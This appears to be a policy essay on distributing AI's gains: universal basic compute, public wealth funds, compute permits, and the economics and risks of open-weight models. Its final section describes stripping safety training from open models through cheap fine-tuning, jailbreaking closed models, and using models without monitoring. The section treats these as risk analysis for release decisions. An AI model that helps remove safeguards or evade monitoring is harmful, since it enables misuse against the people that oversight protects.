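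Vouchers and reserved capacity change who can afford to win an auction, and a cap limits how much anyone can buy. These measures would not stop a criminal gang that already has the money and needs to run only one dangerous job. To stop it, the provider would have to check users before letting them bid, or refuse dangerous requests at any price.

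## Equal shares of compute or of ownership

An auction gives scarce computing time to whoever will pay the most, and the provider usually keeps the money. A government or company could instead begin by giving everyone an equal share of computing time, company stock, or the income from either, depending on the proposal.

### A slice of GPT-7

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested "universal basic compute" on the All-In podcast in May 2024. He had earlier backed a trial of universal basic income, an unconditional cash payment to everyone. According to TechSpot, the trial paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. On the podcast, he wondered whether the future would look more like a world where "everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute", referring to a future model (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*). People could use their slice,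 resell it or donate it to cancer research. Altman liked the idea because "you own like part of the productivity" (Business Insider, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*).

Altman gave no further detail, so it is unclear what a slice would be. It could be an hour on a chip running any model the holder chooses, a number of tokens from OpenAI's model, or a percentage of OpenAI's capacity.

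On any of these readings, universal basic compute would be worth little today. If the world's compute at the end of 2025, as counted by Epoch AI, were divided equally among 8.2 billion people, each person would get about two and a half minutes a day on one H100. At the February 2026 rental price, that share would bring in less than $40 a year. It could replace an income only if compute became far more valuable.

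By 2026, Altman was talking about ownership more broadly. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as saying that he no longer believes in universal basic income as much as he once did and wants "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates the interview to April 30 and gives his reason. He thinks a fixed payment can be useful, but people will need a share in the gains once AI upsets the balance between labour and capital.

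### Five users with equal shares

In the auction example, a provider could run three jobs and five users each wanted one, so an equal share is 0.6 of a job. Suppose the users can trade their shares, and the price settles at $200 a job. The clinic values a job at only $100, so it sells its 0.6 for $120. The student does the same. The bank, the laboratory and the studio each buy the 0.4 they lack for $80, and the provider runs the same three jobs as in the auction.

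Any price between $100 and $300 would lead to those three jobs, because the clinic sells above $100 and the studio buys below $300. Within that range, the price only changes how much buyers pay sellers. At exactly $100, everyone ends up as well off as in the auction with shared proceeds.

If the users can't sell their shares but can divide their jobs, each runs six-tenths of a job. If that is worth six-tenths as much as a whole job, the total value falls to $1,143. The student gets $3 of value from compute that the bank could have used to finish its job. If the jobs can't be divided, nobody finishes one until they have saved shares from several rounds.

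The last column below shows a very unequal start, in which the bank owns all three places and sells two of them for $200 each.

| User | Equal shares, no resale | Equal shares, resale at $200 | Bank owns everything, resale at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $540 | $820 | $1,300 |
| Laboratory | $360 | $520 | $400 |
| Studio | $180 | $220 | $100 |
| Clinic | $60 | $120 | $0 |
| Student | $3 | $120 | $0 |
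| Total | $1,143 | $1,800 | $1,800 |

If people can easily resell their shares of compute, the initial division determines who gets the money but not who ends up using the compute. A government that cares about poverty can therefore hand out equal shares without worrying that the compute will go to waste.

The separation is less clean when a user is short of cash. Suppose the clinic's job would do thousands of dollars' worth of good, but the clinic has only $100 to spend. Because it already owns 0.6 of a job, it needs to buy only another 0.4, which it can afford at up to $250 a job. The studio will still outbid it, but the clinic would win if it had a little over $120 in cash. An equal share helps the clinic in the same way as a voucher, except that the clinic can sell the share and spend the money on something else, such as a nurse.

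### Equal budgets

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin combined equal shares with a market in his 1981 essay on equality of resources. He imagines castaways dividing up everything on an uninhabited island. Each gets the same number of clamshells to spend in an auction, because identical piles of goods would be unfair to a castaway who hated the food in them. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until every lot has a buyer and nobody wants to bid again. The result passes Dworkin's envy test if no castaway would rather have somebody else's bundle.

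Economists know a version of this as competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, which Hal Varian analysed in 1974. Everyone gets the same budget and buys the bundle they like best within it, and prices adjust until total demand equals supply. The result passes the envy test because anyone could have bought anyone else's bundle.

Suppose the clinic and the studio share a machine with 10 free hours in the daytime and 20 at night. The clinic values a daytime hour as much as three night hours, while the studio doesn't care when it works. An equal split gives each of them 5 daytime and 10 night hours, worth 25 night hours to the clinic and 15 to the studio. If each of them instead gets 100 points to spend, prices settle at 10 points for a daytime hour and 5 for a night hour. The clinic buys all the daytime hours, worth 30 night hours to it, and the studio buys all 20 night hours. Both do better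 than with the equal split, and neither would swap its hours for the other's.

Points that people can't exchange for money lose this advantage when there is only one thing to buy, because everyone spends their whole budget on it and gets an equal amount. Song (2026) shows in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* that equal points then produce the greatest total benefit only if everyone values the good equally. A market would give more of it to people who value it more, but also to people who inherited more money. Points therefore suit a computing centre that offers different chips at different times better than a single queue.

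Equal budgets also ignore differences in need. A blind person who relies on a model to read needs more compute than a neighbour who uses it for recipes. Dworkin recognised this problem and proposed paying disabled people the amount that people would have insured themselves for if they hadn't known their own risk of disability.

### Cash, stock and public funds

Most proposals for spreading the gains from AI would give people money or property rather than compute. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare them by how much control people get over the capital that earns the income. With a basic income, people have control only by voting for the governments that tax and regulate companies. A public fund lets the government vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves. As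 the option with the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a device that can switch off some of the machines, much as workers can now go on strike.

A share of compute, such as credit on OpenAI's computers, gives its holder no vote in the company and no claim on its profits.

People who care about control worry that governments support their citizens partly because they need them to work, so if robots did all the work, a basic income might depend on the goodwill of the robots' owners. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since every rich country already supports many old and disabled people who don't work. They also ask why the state should hand out shares rather than cash, which people could use to buy shares. Possible reasons are that people might save too little, and that concentrated ownership might harm everyone, including those who chose not to buy.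 A big fund may also invest more cheaply than millions of small owners.

In its April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that, as Gardels quotes it, would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Investing in businesses that use AI makes sense because innovators have usually kept only a small part of the gains from their inventions.

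The paper doesn't say where the fund's money would come from. Salvaggio, in Tech Policy Press, calls the mechanisms vague, and OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Gardels points to Altman's separate suggestion that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, which they could pay in shares. If the fund never sold its shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 27.

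In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the American public an immediate 50% stake in the major AI companies, as reported by Hale (2026) in *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values the fund at $7 trillion, or about $20,600 for each American. A 4% annual payout would give each person a little over $800. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports majority support in a survey about making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund.

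Cameron objects that AI companies are nothing like the industries behind the public funds of Norway and Alaska. An oil field brings in cash while it lasts, whereas an AI company that spends everything on chips pays no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay citizens. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a government with so much at stake would make sure the companies never failed. The companies might welcome that protection, and Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. These objections are weaker against a fund that holds small stakes in thousands of businesses, because it could let any one of them fail.

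### Permits that pay a dividend

A government could also charge for the right to build compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) recommends a scenario, "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to limit how many chips and robots companies may make. Companies bid for tradable permits, and the revenue pays for a "Citizen's Dividend".

Suppose the US government auctions permits for a million new chips this year, and each chip will earn $5,000 more over its life than it costs to build and run. Competing companies will bid close to $5,000 per permit, so the government will collect nearly $5 billion, or about $15 per American. If the government issued so many permits that this extra profit disappeared, the permits would sell for nothing.

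The revenue depends on scarcity, which the limit helps create, and AI users pay for it through higher prices. People who use little AI would still gain overall, because they get the same dividend as everyone else. Plan A limits compute mainly for safety. A government that only wanted money would do better to tax chips than to prevent companies from making them.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the dividend in the scenario rises with the production of compute, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Paying 340 million Americans the 2033 amount would cost $8.5 trillion a year. The 2035 amount is 64 times as large, yet Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview about the plan, say that countries cap growth at one doubling a year, or fourfold over two years. Much of the increase probably comes from how the scenario adjusts for collapsing prices.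 The dollar amounts are best ignored, but the method could work at any scale.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats the permits as a tax on chips and robots combined with a basic income. This tax would be harder for companies to evade than one on their later profits, because they have to pay it before they build.

### Why the returns might go to machines

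Growiec and colleagues, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, ask which of these schemes would still reduce inequality if AI could do every job better than people. In their model, the economy needs physical capital, *K*, which includes chips and robots as well as ordinary machines. It also needs thinking, *S*, which people and AI both supply. One form of the model gives output as

*Y* = (α*K*^θ + (1 − α)*S*^θ)^(1/θ)

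where θ is negative. That means machines and thinking need each other, as a robot is useless without instructions and instructions are useless without a robot.

With α = ½ and θ = −1, one unit of machines and one unit of thinking, all of it human, produce an output of 1, which workers and the owners of machines split equally. If AI that can fully replace people then raises the amount of thinking to nine units, output rises only to 1.8, because there are no more machines than before. The owners of machines get 90% of it, or 1.62. The other 0.18 pays for all nine units of thinking, and people supply only one of them, so wages fall from 0.5 to 0.02. AI software also earns little per unit, because there is so much of it.

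Ownership of machines then determines almost everybody's income, and that ownership is very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures for the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

Growiec and colleagues therefore favour schemes that spread the returns on compute and robots. In theory, a tax and a shared fund can give the same result. Suppose one person owns machines that earn $100 and another owns nothing. A 50% tax, shared equally, leaves them with $75 and $25. So does putting half of the machines into a fund that pays them both equally. Growiec and colleagues expect the fund to last longer because its payments grow with the machines' earnings. Under a tax, owners can move their profits abroad or lobby to stop the payments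 from growing.

The option Growiec and colleagues like least is a token tax, a charge on each use of a model. Irwin, Wu and Barez defend this tax in *Token Taxes* because governments could enforce it by monitoring compute and collect it in the country where people use the AI. Growiec and colleagues agree that it could reduce inequality at first, perhaps more than a tax on capital would. But if software becomes as plentiful as in the example, there will be little income left to tax.

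These conclusions assume, among other things, that AI can do all the essential work. If some of it still needs people, that work becomes scarce and well paid, and labour keeps a steady share of income. Spreading capital would still reduce inequality, but wages would matter too.

Another condition is that chips and robots stay scarcer than software. If robots could build more robots as fast as AI improved, the owners' share would stop rising. The model also leaves out market power, which matters a lot for frontier AI. A company with the only model of its kind could keep charging high prices, and a tax on tokens would keep raising money. Finally, people have to stay in control of AI, and governments have to be able to stop capital from leaving.

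Nobody knows yet which of these conditions will hold. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) study several possible futures for the American economy and conclude that policies that work in many of them are especially valuable. Shares do well by this standard. They pay little if AI earns little, but then most people would probably still have their wages.

### Selling too cheaply

Altman's version lets people resell their compute, while Growiec and colleagues say people must not be able to transfer their capital shares. The two rules are compatible if people can sell today's compute but not their right to future compute. The student in the example gains by selling today's share because he will get another tomorrow.

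Selling the permanent right is riskier. A right that pays $100 a year is worth about $2,000 to an investor who wants a 5% return. Someone paying 25% interest on a debt would gain by selling the right for anything above $400. Many poor holders would therefore sell, and ownership would end up about as concentrated as before. Something similar happened in Russia, which gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992. Many quickly sold theirs for a few dollars.

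A ban on sales must also cover loans, since a person who borrows against all future payments has in effect sold them. Trammell and Ho note that Americans already can't borrow against their social security. But a ban hurts someone who needs the money for an operation. Song shows that cash is at least as good for the recipient as goods they can't resell, unless people make poor choices or their choices affect others. Giving compute directly is cheaper only if the aim is to make sure everyone uses a minimum amount.

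Even monthly resale reduces safety, because a provider can check its own customers but will struggle to check whoever buys compute from them. A criminal gang could collect small shares from thousands of people who have done nothing suspicious.

### Compute that loses its value

A slice defined as a fixed number of tokens from one model would lose value fastest, because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. A fixed number of chip-hours would lose value more slowly, because better software gets more out of the same chip. But the world's stock of compute tripled during 2025, so even that slice would have shrunk to a third of its original share. The safest definition is a percentage of all the compute available each year.

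A constant percentage of compute could still become worthless if compute stopped being scarce. Song compares two cases in which AI improves. In the first, chips are one input among several and demand for AI stops growing, so the income from owning chips falls from 64 to almost nothing, in the model's arbitrary units. In the second, chips firmly limit what AI can produce and demand exceeds that limit, so the income rises from 446 to 607. The shortages of 2026 look more like the second case, but they may not last. Company stock spreads this risk, since a company can earn money from its models or its customers even when compute is cheap.

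### Dependence on the issuer

Weeks objects that compute credits could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on companies. People could use a share of GPT-7's compute only at OpenAI, much as some mining companies once paid workers in tokens that only the company store accepted. OpenAI could lower the share's value by changing the usage limits or retiring the model. It would also gain a billion captive customers, possibly at public expense.

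Resale helps only a little, because the buyer has to use the same company. A government could instead issue credits that any approved provider must accept, and pay providers the market price for each credit. Recipients could then leave a bad provider, but they would depend on the government to keep issuing the credits, as they would with a basic income.

### People outside the scheme

OpenAI's fund is for "every citizen". If that means American citizens, it leaves out about 96% of the world, including nearly everyone with the strongest moral claim to a share. It also leaves out more than 20 million people who live in the United States without being citizens, many of whom pay taxes there. Sanders's $7 trillion would come to about $850 each if it were split equally among everyone in the world. American voters are unlikely to choose that over the $20,600 each they would get if it were split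 only within the United States. Even under Plan A, where other countries get a share of the wealth for following its rules, non-Americans receive a smaller dividend.

Other countries can set up their own funds. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) argues for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help to build the machines and share the returns. But a country without a leading AI company has to buy its stake, while the United States could demand one from companies on its own territory. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, wherever it has its headquarters. A token tax would work similarly, and may be the most practical of these schemes for a country that uses a lot of AI but owns very little of it, even if the revenue eventually fades.

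## Open weights: what publication gives, and to whom

Auctions, equal shares and dividends all leave the model with its developer. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download a copy without bidding or waiting for a share. But running the model still takes compute, so who gains depends on its size, the terms of its licence and who has the chips to run it.

### What a developer publishes

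Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, released Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, in two steps. It began selling access through its website and API on July 16. Eleven days later it put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Moonshot published the weights, some code and a technical report, but not the training data. This is normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Users can change such a model, but they can't check what data it was trained on or retrain it from scratch. Apertus, the Swiss public model, is a rare exception.

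Moonshot's licence for K3 lets anyone download the model and use it inside their own organisation for free, so a hospital can run it for its own staff without paying. But a company that sells access to models, such as Amazon, must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, K2, only required very large products to display the model's name.

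### What a copy costs to run

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token, so K3 uses only 104 billion weights per token, about a quarter as many as Llama. But the next token may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay in memory.

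This design suits a host with thousands of customers, whose combined requests keep most of the experts in use. A single user needs just as much memory but leaves most of it idle.

Moonshot stores most of the weights in half a byte each. Even so, K3 fills 20 H100 chips, and since servers usually hold eight, the smallest practical set is 24. At the February 2026 rental price of $2.29 an hour per chip, that set would cost about $1,300 a day, or $480,000 a year, before paying any engineers. Newer chips have more memory, and Moonshot's page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. For a service with many users, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute, which would cost about $3,500 a day if they were H100s.

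Most people will therefore pay somebody else to run K3. Seven companies were already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter when Willison wrote about the release on July 27. Most charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 2.4 cents. An office of 500 people who each send 20 such requests a day would pay $240 a day, less than a fifth of the rent for 24 chips. Renting the chips would be cheaper only above about 55,000 requests a day.

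The smaller version of Apertus, by contrast, fits in an ordinary laptop's memory, because its 8 billion weights take up only 4 gigabytes at half a byte each. The laptop has to read all the weights to produce one token, so if its memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, it can write at most 25 tokens a second. That is still faster than most people read. At 20 tokens a second and 50 watts, a million tokens would take 14 hours and use about 12 cents' worth of electricity.

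Anyone with a recent laptop therefore gains directly from a small open model, even without an internet connection, but smaller models perform worse. Mozilla compared the best open models for different sizes of machine, using an index that combines many tests. In September 2026, the best model that fits on a single server was ten points below the top score, and the best one for a single chip was 23 points below.

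The cost of computing is an obstacle even for some professionals. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers, and 27% named it as a challenge in using open models, more than named any other challenge. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

### Adapting a model

People who have the weights can also train the model further on their own material, such as a court's past judgments, without having to change every weight. Suppose one part of the model is a grid of 7,168 by 7,168 numbers, or about 51 million weights, where 7,168 is the width of K3's layers. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves this grid unchanged and trains two much smaller ones, of 7,168 by 16 and 16 by 7,168. Multiplying the two gives a correction for the whole grid, but together they contain only about 229,000 numbers, less than half a percent of the original.

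The result is a small file that people can share and add to their own copies of the model. But the machine that does the training still has to hold the full model. A university department can adapt the smaller Apertus on one chip, whereas adapting K3 takes a cluster.

A strong open model can also help people who never run it, because other developers can use it as the teacher for a smaller model. Its own developer can also keep training it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3's October successor as the same model with much more later-stage training.

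### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by finding the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, does this for hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

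Its December follow-up is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes the same comparison using an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) cover AI ability in general.

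| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, up to 7 on long attacks |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 months, from the release dates |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Dborin, June | Average of 18 tests | Best on each test | Just under 5 months |
| Raschka, December | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
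| Raschka, December | General index | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

A gap of three to seven months is shorter than the six months to a year that the physicists' guide cited. AISI's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months, but its December results suggest that the gap has stopped shrinking. Dborin's title is partly a joke about this kind of trend. One popular index projected that the gap would reach zero on December 3, 2026, but the average across all 18 tests had hardly changed. On that day, Raschka estimated that the best open model was 93 days behind.

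A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July, British and American government testers tried K3 on hacking tasks, including some that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Closed models had made unusually large gains in hacking that April, and open models hadn't yet caught up.

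The gap is smaller in other kinds of work. K3 debuted in first place in a ranking where developers judge websites without knowing which model built them. In professional tasks such as reports and spreadsheets, Mozilla puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ahead of K3 by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their own staff could be further ahead.

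### Use and price

By 2026, people were using open models on a large scale. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, were open. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled in late March.

Open models earn much less than closed models. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* puts their share of all tokens at a third, and Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report* puts their share of AI revenue at 4%. If the two figures cover the same market, which is uncertain, open models earn about a twelfth as much per token as closed models.

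Users get much of that difference as lower prices. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

In theory, competition between hosts should push the price of an open model down towards the cost of running it, but K3's hosts mostly charged the same as Moonshot, at least at first. K3's licence may keep prices up, because Moonshot has been seeking as much as 30% of what hosts earn from the model. At 30%, a host that needs $7 to cover its costs would have to charge $10.

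In August, the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the earlier level, which Mozilla calls the first increase in the list price of an open model. Publication limits such increases because customers can move to another host that runs the same weights, which Anthropic's customers can't do with Fable.

### The industry's letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a letter of July 24 in which 25 companies and other organisations asked American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

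The economic case for open weights begins with access. They let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". A hospital, for example, could sort its letters with a small model and pay for a frontier model only in difficult cases.

The signatories argue that competition "keeps the gains of AI broadly shared". They expect rivalry to spread from developers to cloud services, chips and applications when many firms can offer and adapt the same model. They also want customers to keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider. They admit that nobody can take back published weights, but think openness helps defenders more than a ban would.

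Most of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia and Dell sell the machines that run open models. Microsoft rents out such machines. A month after the letter, it was in talks to host K3, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish their own models. Perplexity and Replit build products on other companies' models, so cheaper models reduce their costs. The letter also defends distillation, which helps companies catch up with the leader.

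OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which didn't sign, have the opposite interest because a good open model limits what they can charge. The economic case is still largely right about price, as AISI's figures suggest, but it is weaker on access. The signatories partly concede this when they ask the government to provide more compute for start-ups and researchers.

### Privacy, research and local languages

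AISI has no model to sell and spends much of its time warning about misuse, but it agrees that open weights have several of the same benefits. An organisation that runs its own copy can keep its data away from the developer, so a clinic needn't send patient records to anybody. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, and some safety research is impossible without the weights.

Users also get a model that nobody else can change or retire. When OpenAI replaced the model behind free ChatGPT in October, its users had no choice. Someone with a copy of Apertus can keep using the same version as long as they like. Mozilla sums up this argument as "Be owners, not renters". People who use K3 through a host are still renters, though they can look for another host if theirs drops the model.

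Openness can matter even more to people whom companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

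The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* describes TildeOpen, a language model with 30 billion weights that the Latvian company Tilde released in 2025. It is too large for a phone but doesn't need a cluster. At one byte per weight it fits on a single H100, which rents for about $55 a day, so a newspaper or a ministry could afford its own copy. All these projects also needed people with the right skills and data. A published model saves such groups money, but they still have to train it to handle a language such as Māori.

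### Why companies publish

Publishing a model's weights gives away something expensive to make, so companies need a reason to do it. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed. Interconnected reports that the model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish later ones. Developers who would never have paid an unknown start-up could then try its models and recommend them.

The publicity seems to bring in paying customers. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that the company's recurring revenue passed $100 million a year about a month after it released K2.5, an earlier open model. Some businesses offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority on its computers. The surge may have come more from K2.5's quality than from its openness.

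Moonshot also has too few chips to serve everyone who wants its models. It had to stop accepting new customers for a while after launching K3. It loses nothing when another company handles a request that it can't, and its new licence could earn it a share of the payment.

Companies that sell chips or cloud services have a simpler motive. Their products and AI models are what economists call complements, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Every free model gives Nvidia's customers another reason to buy chips. Amazon, which released the weights of Ergo on December 1, can rent out the machines needed to run it.

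### What would make them stop

None of these reasons is permanent. A company that has become famous no longer needs the publicity, and one that gets enough chips can keep all the revenue by serving every customer itself. Alibaba has offered the most advanced version of its Qwen model only through its own cloud business, the largest in China. Moonshot is preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and its new shareholders may ask why it gives away its main product.

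A developer can also gradually retreat from open publication. Moonshot made K3's licence stricter than K2's, and it sells each new model for a week or two before publishing the weights. It could extend that delay to six months and still describe its models as open.

Governments could intervene. Reuters reports that American officials accuse Moonshot of copying from Claude Fable and of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. In July, the US Treasury Secretary said he might put the company on a trade blacklist.

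Interconnected points out that the new licence makes Moonshot easier to block. One former American official thinks courts might treat a free download as an exempt transfer of information, but a contract with an American cloud company is plainly a business deal, which the government has clearer powers to forbid. The licence is meant to earn Moonshot more from its weights, but it also makes hosting them riskier for American companies.

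Publishers also need chips for their next model. In November, Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to remotely use Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the United States announced a rule against such access, according to *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* in The Information.

### Whether publication disperses power

Open weights weaken a closed developer's power to threaten its customers. If OpenAI cuts off a company that has no alternative, the company loses everything it did with AI. If the company can switch to K3.1 Pro, it loses about three months of progress and has to pay to switch, which most businesses could tolerate.

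Publishing a model's weights passes some of the developer's power to whoever owns the computers. Moonshot has been negotiating with three of the five American firms that hold most of the world's AI compute about hosting K3. But running a model takes far less compute than training one, so publication spreads the use of AI much more than the ability to create it. K3 fits on 24 H100s, about one part in 600,000 of the world's supply, so thousands of universities, companies and governments could get that many, and no cloud company could easily stop all of them.

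Users also depend on a few publishers for new open models. Chinese developers built seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's August top ten. If they stopped publishing, everyone would keep the weights they already had, but the best new open models would come from American companies, whose best open model was about three months behind China's in December. If the Americans stopped too, open models would fall further behind with each new closed release.

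A public developer would be under less pressure to stop publishing weights. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus have no shareholders and no cloud business to protect. However, even the larger Apertus model is much weaker than K3.

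## Whether to hold back the weights of dangerous models

The argument for keeping the most capable models closed is that publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over who uses it and for what. Once K3 was on Hugging Face, for example, nobody could take it away from the hospitals and universities that had downloaded it, or from any criminals who had.

### What a developer gives up

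If Moonshot discovered that its open-weight model K3 could help people make a weapon, it could delete its own upload but not everyone else's copies. A company that keeps its weights can repair or withdraw a model within hours. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't close a published one. Waiting too long is therefore easier to correct than publishing too early, though people who would have used the model well go without it in the meantime.

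Publishing a model's weights also lets people use it without being monitored. Anthropic can notice when an account is used all night to ask for help with break-ins, and close it, but nobody else can see what a gang does with a model on its own machines.

Safeguards are also weaker once a model's weights are released. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this by training the model further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. Only one skilled team has to do this, because it can upload the altered model for people who couldn't have made it. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model on their own harmless material.

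Closed models have some of the same faults. People get past the safeguards by wording requests in certain ways, which is called jailbreaking, and researchers have removed safeguards through the services that let customers adapt a closed model. But the provider of a closed model can spot this and cut the customer off.

The size of the best open models gives some protection, because large models are expensive to run. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from people with money and skill. The chips needed to run K3 cost about $1,300 a day, which would deter a teenager but not a gang hoping for a large ransom.

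Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more durable safeguard, because the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist later tampering much better and do just as well at unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing documents along with a question, and researchers don't yet know exactly which material produces which ability. Other researchers are trying to confine risky abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could leave out of the published version. So far this has worked only in small models.

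### The harm a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. Suppose 4 of every 100 gangs that try to break into a hospital's computers succeed with existing tools, and 10 would succeed with a newly published model. The marginal risk is 6 in 100. If another company had already published an equally good model, 10 would succeed anyway, and the new release would add almost no risk.

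Progress in closed models can change both numbers. If gangs can jailbreak a closed model, an open model that matches it adds little to what they can already do. Defenders who have used the closed model for six months may also have repaired many of the flaws that attackers could find with the open one. A release that would have been reckless in January can therefore be acceptable in July. But if the closed model's safeguards held and hospitals repaired nothing, releasing the open model in July does as much harm as it would have done in January.

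Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much checking a release needs. A model that surpasses the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simpler evaluation.

They also point out that small increases add up. If ten successive releases each help one more gang in every hundred, each looks harmless compared with the last, but together they help ten more. A developer who compares each release only with what's already available will never find a reason to stop. The measure therefore needs to be paired with an absolute limit. It also needs better data, because most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with the tools people already have.

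### Attackers and defenders

In the July letter, Nvidia and the other signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that openness makes people safer overall. They say that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models that are just as good, and that openness lets many independent teams find and repair flaws. They add that closed models can fail too, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. The letter had 25 signatories at first and more than 200 by August. OpenAI and Google were among those that joined later, but Anthropic had still not signed.

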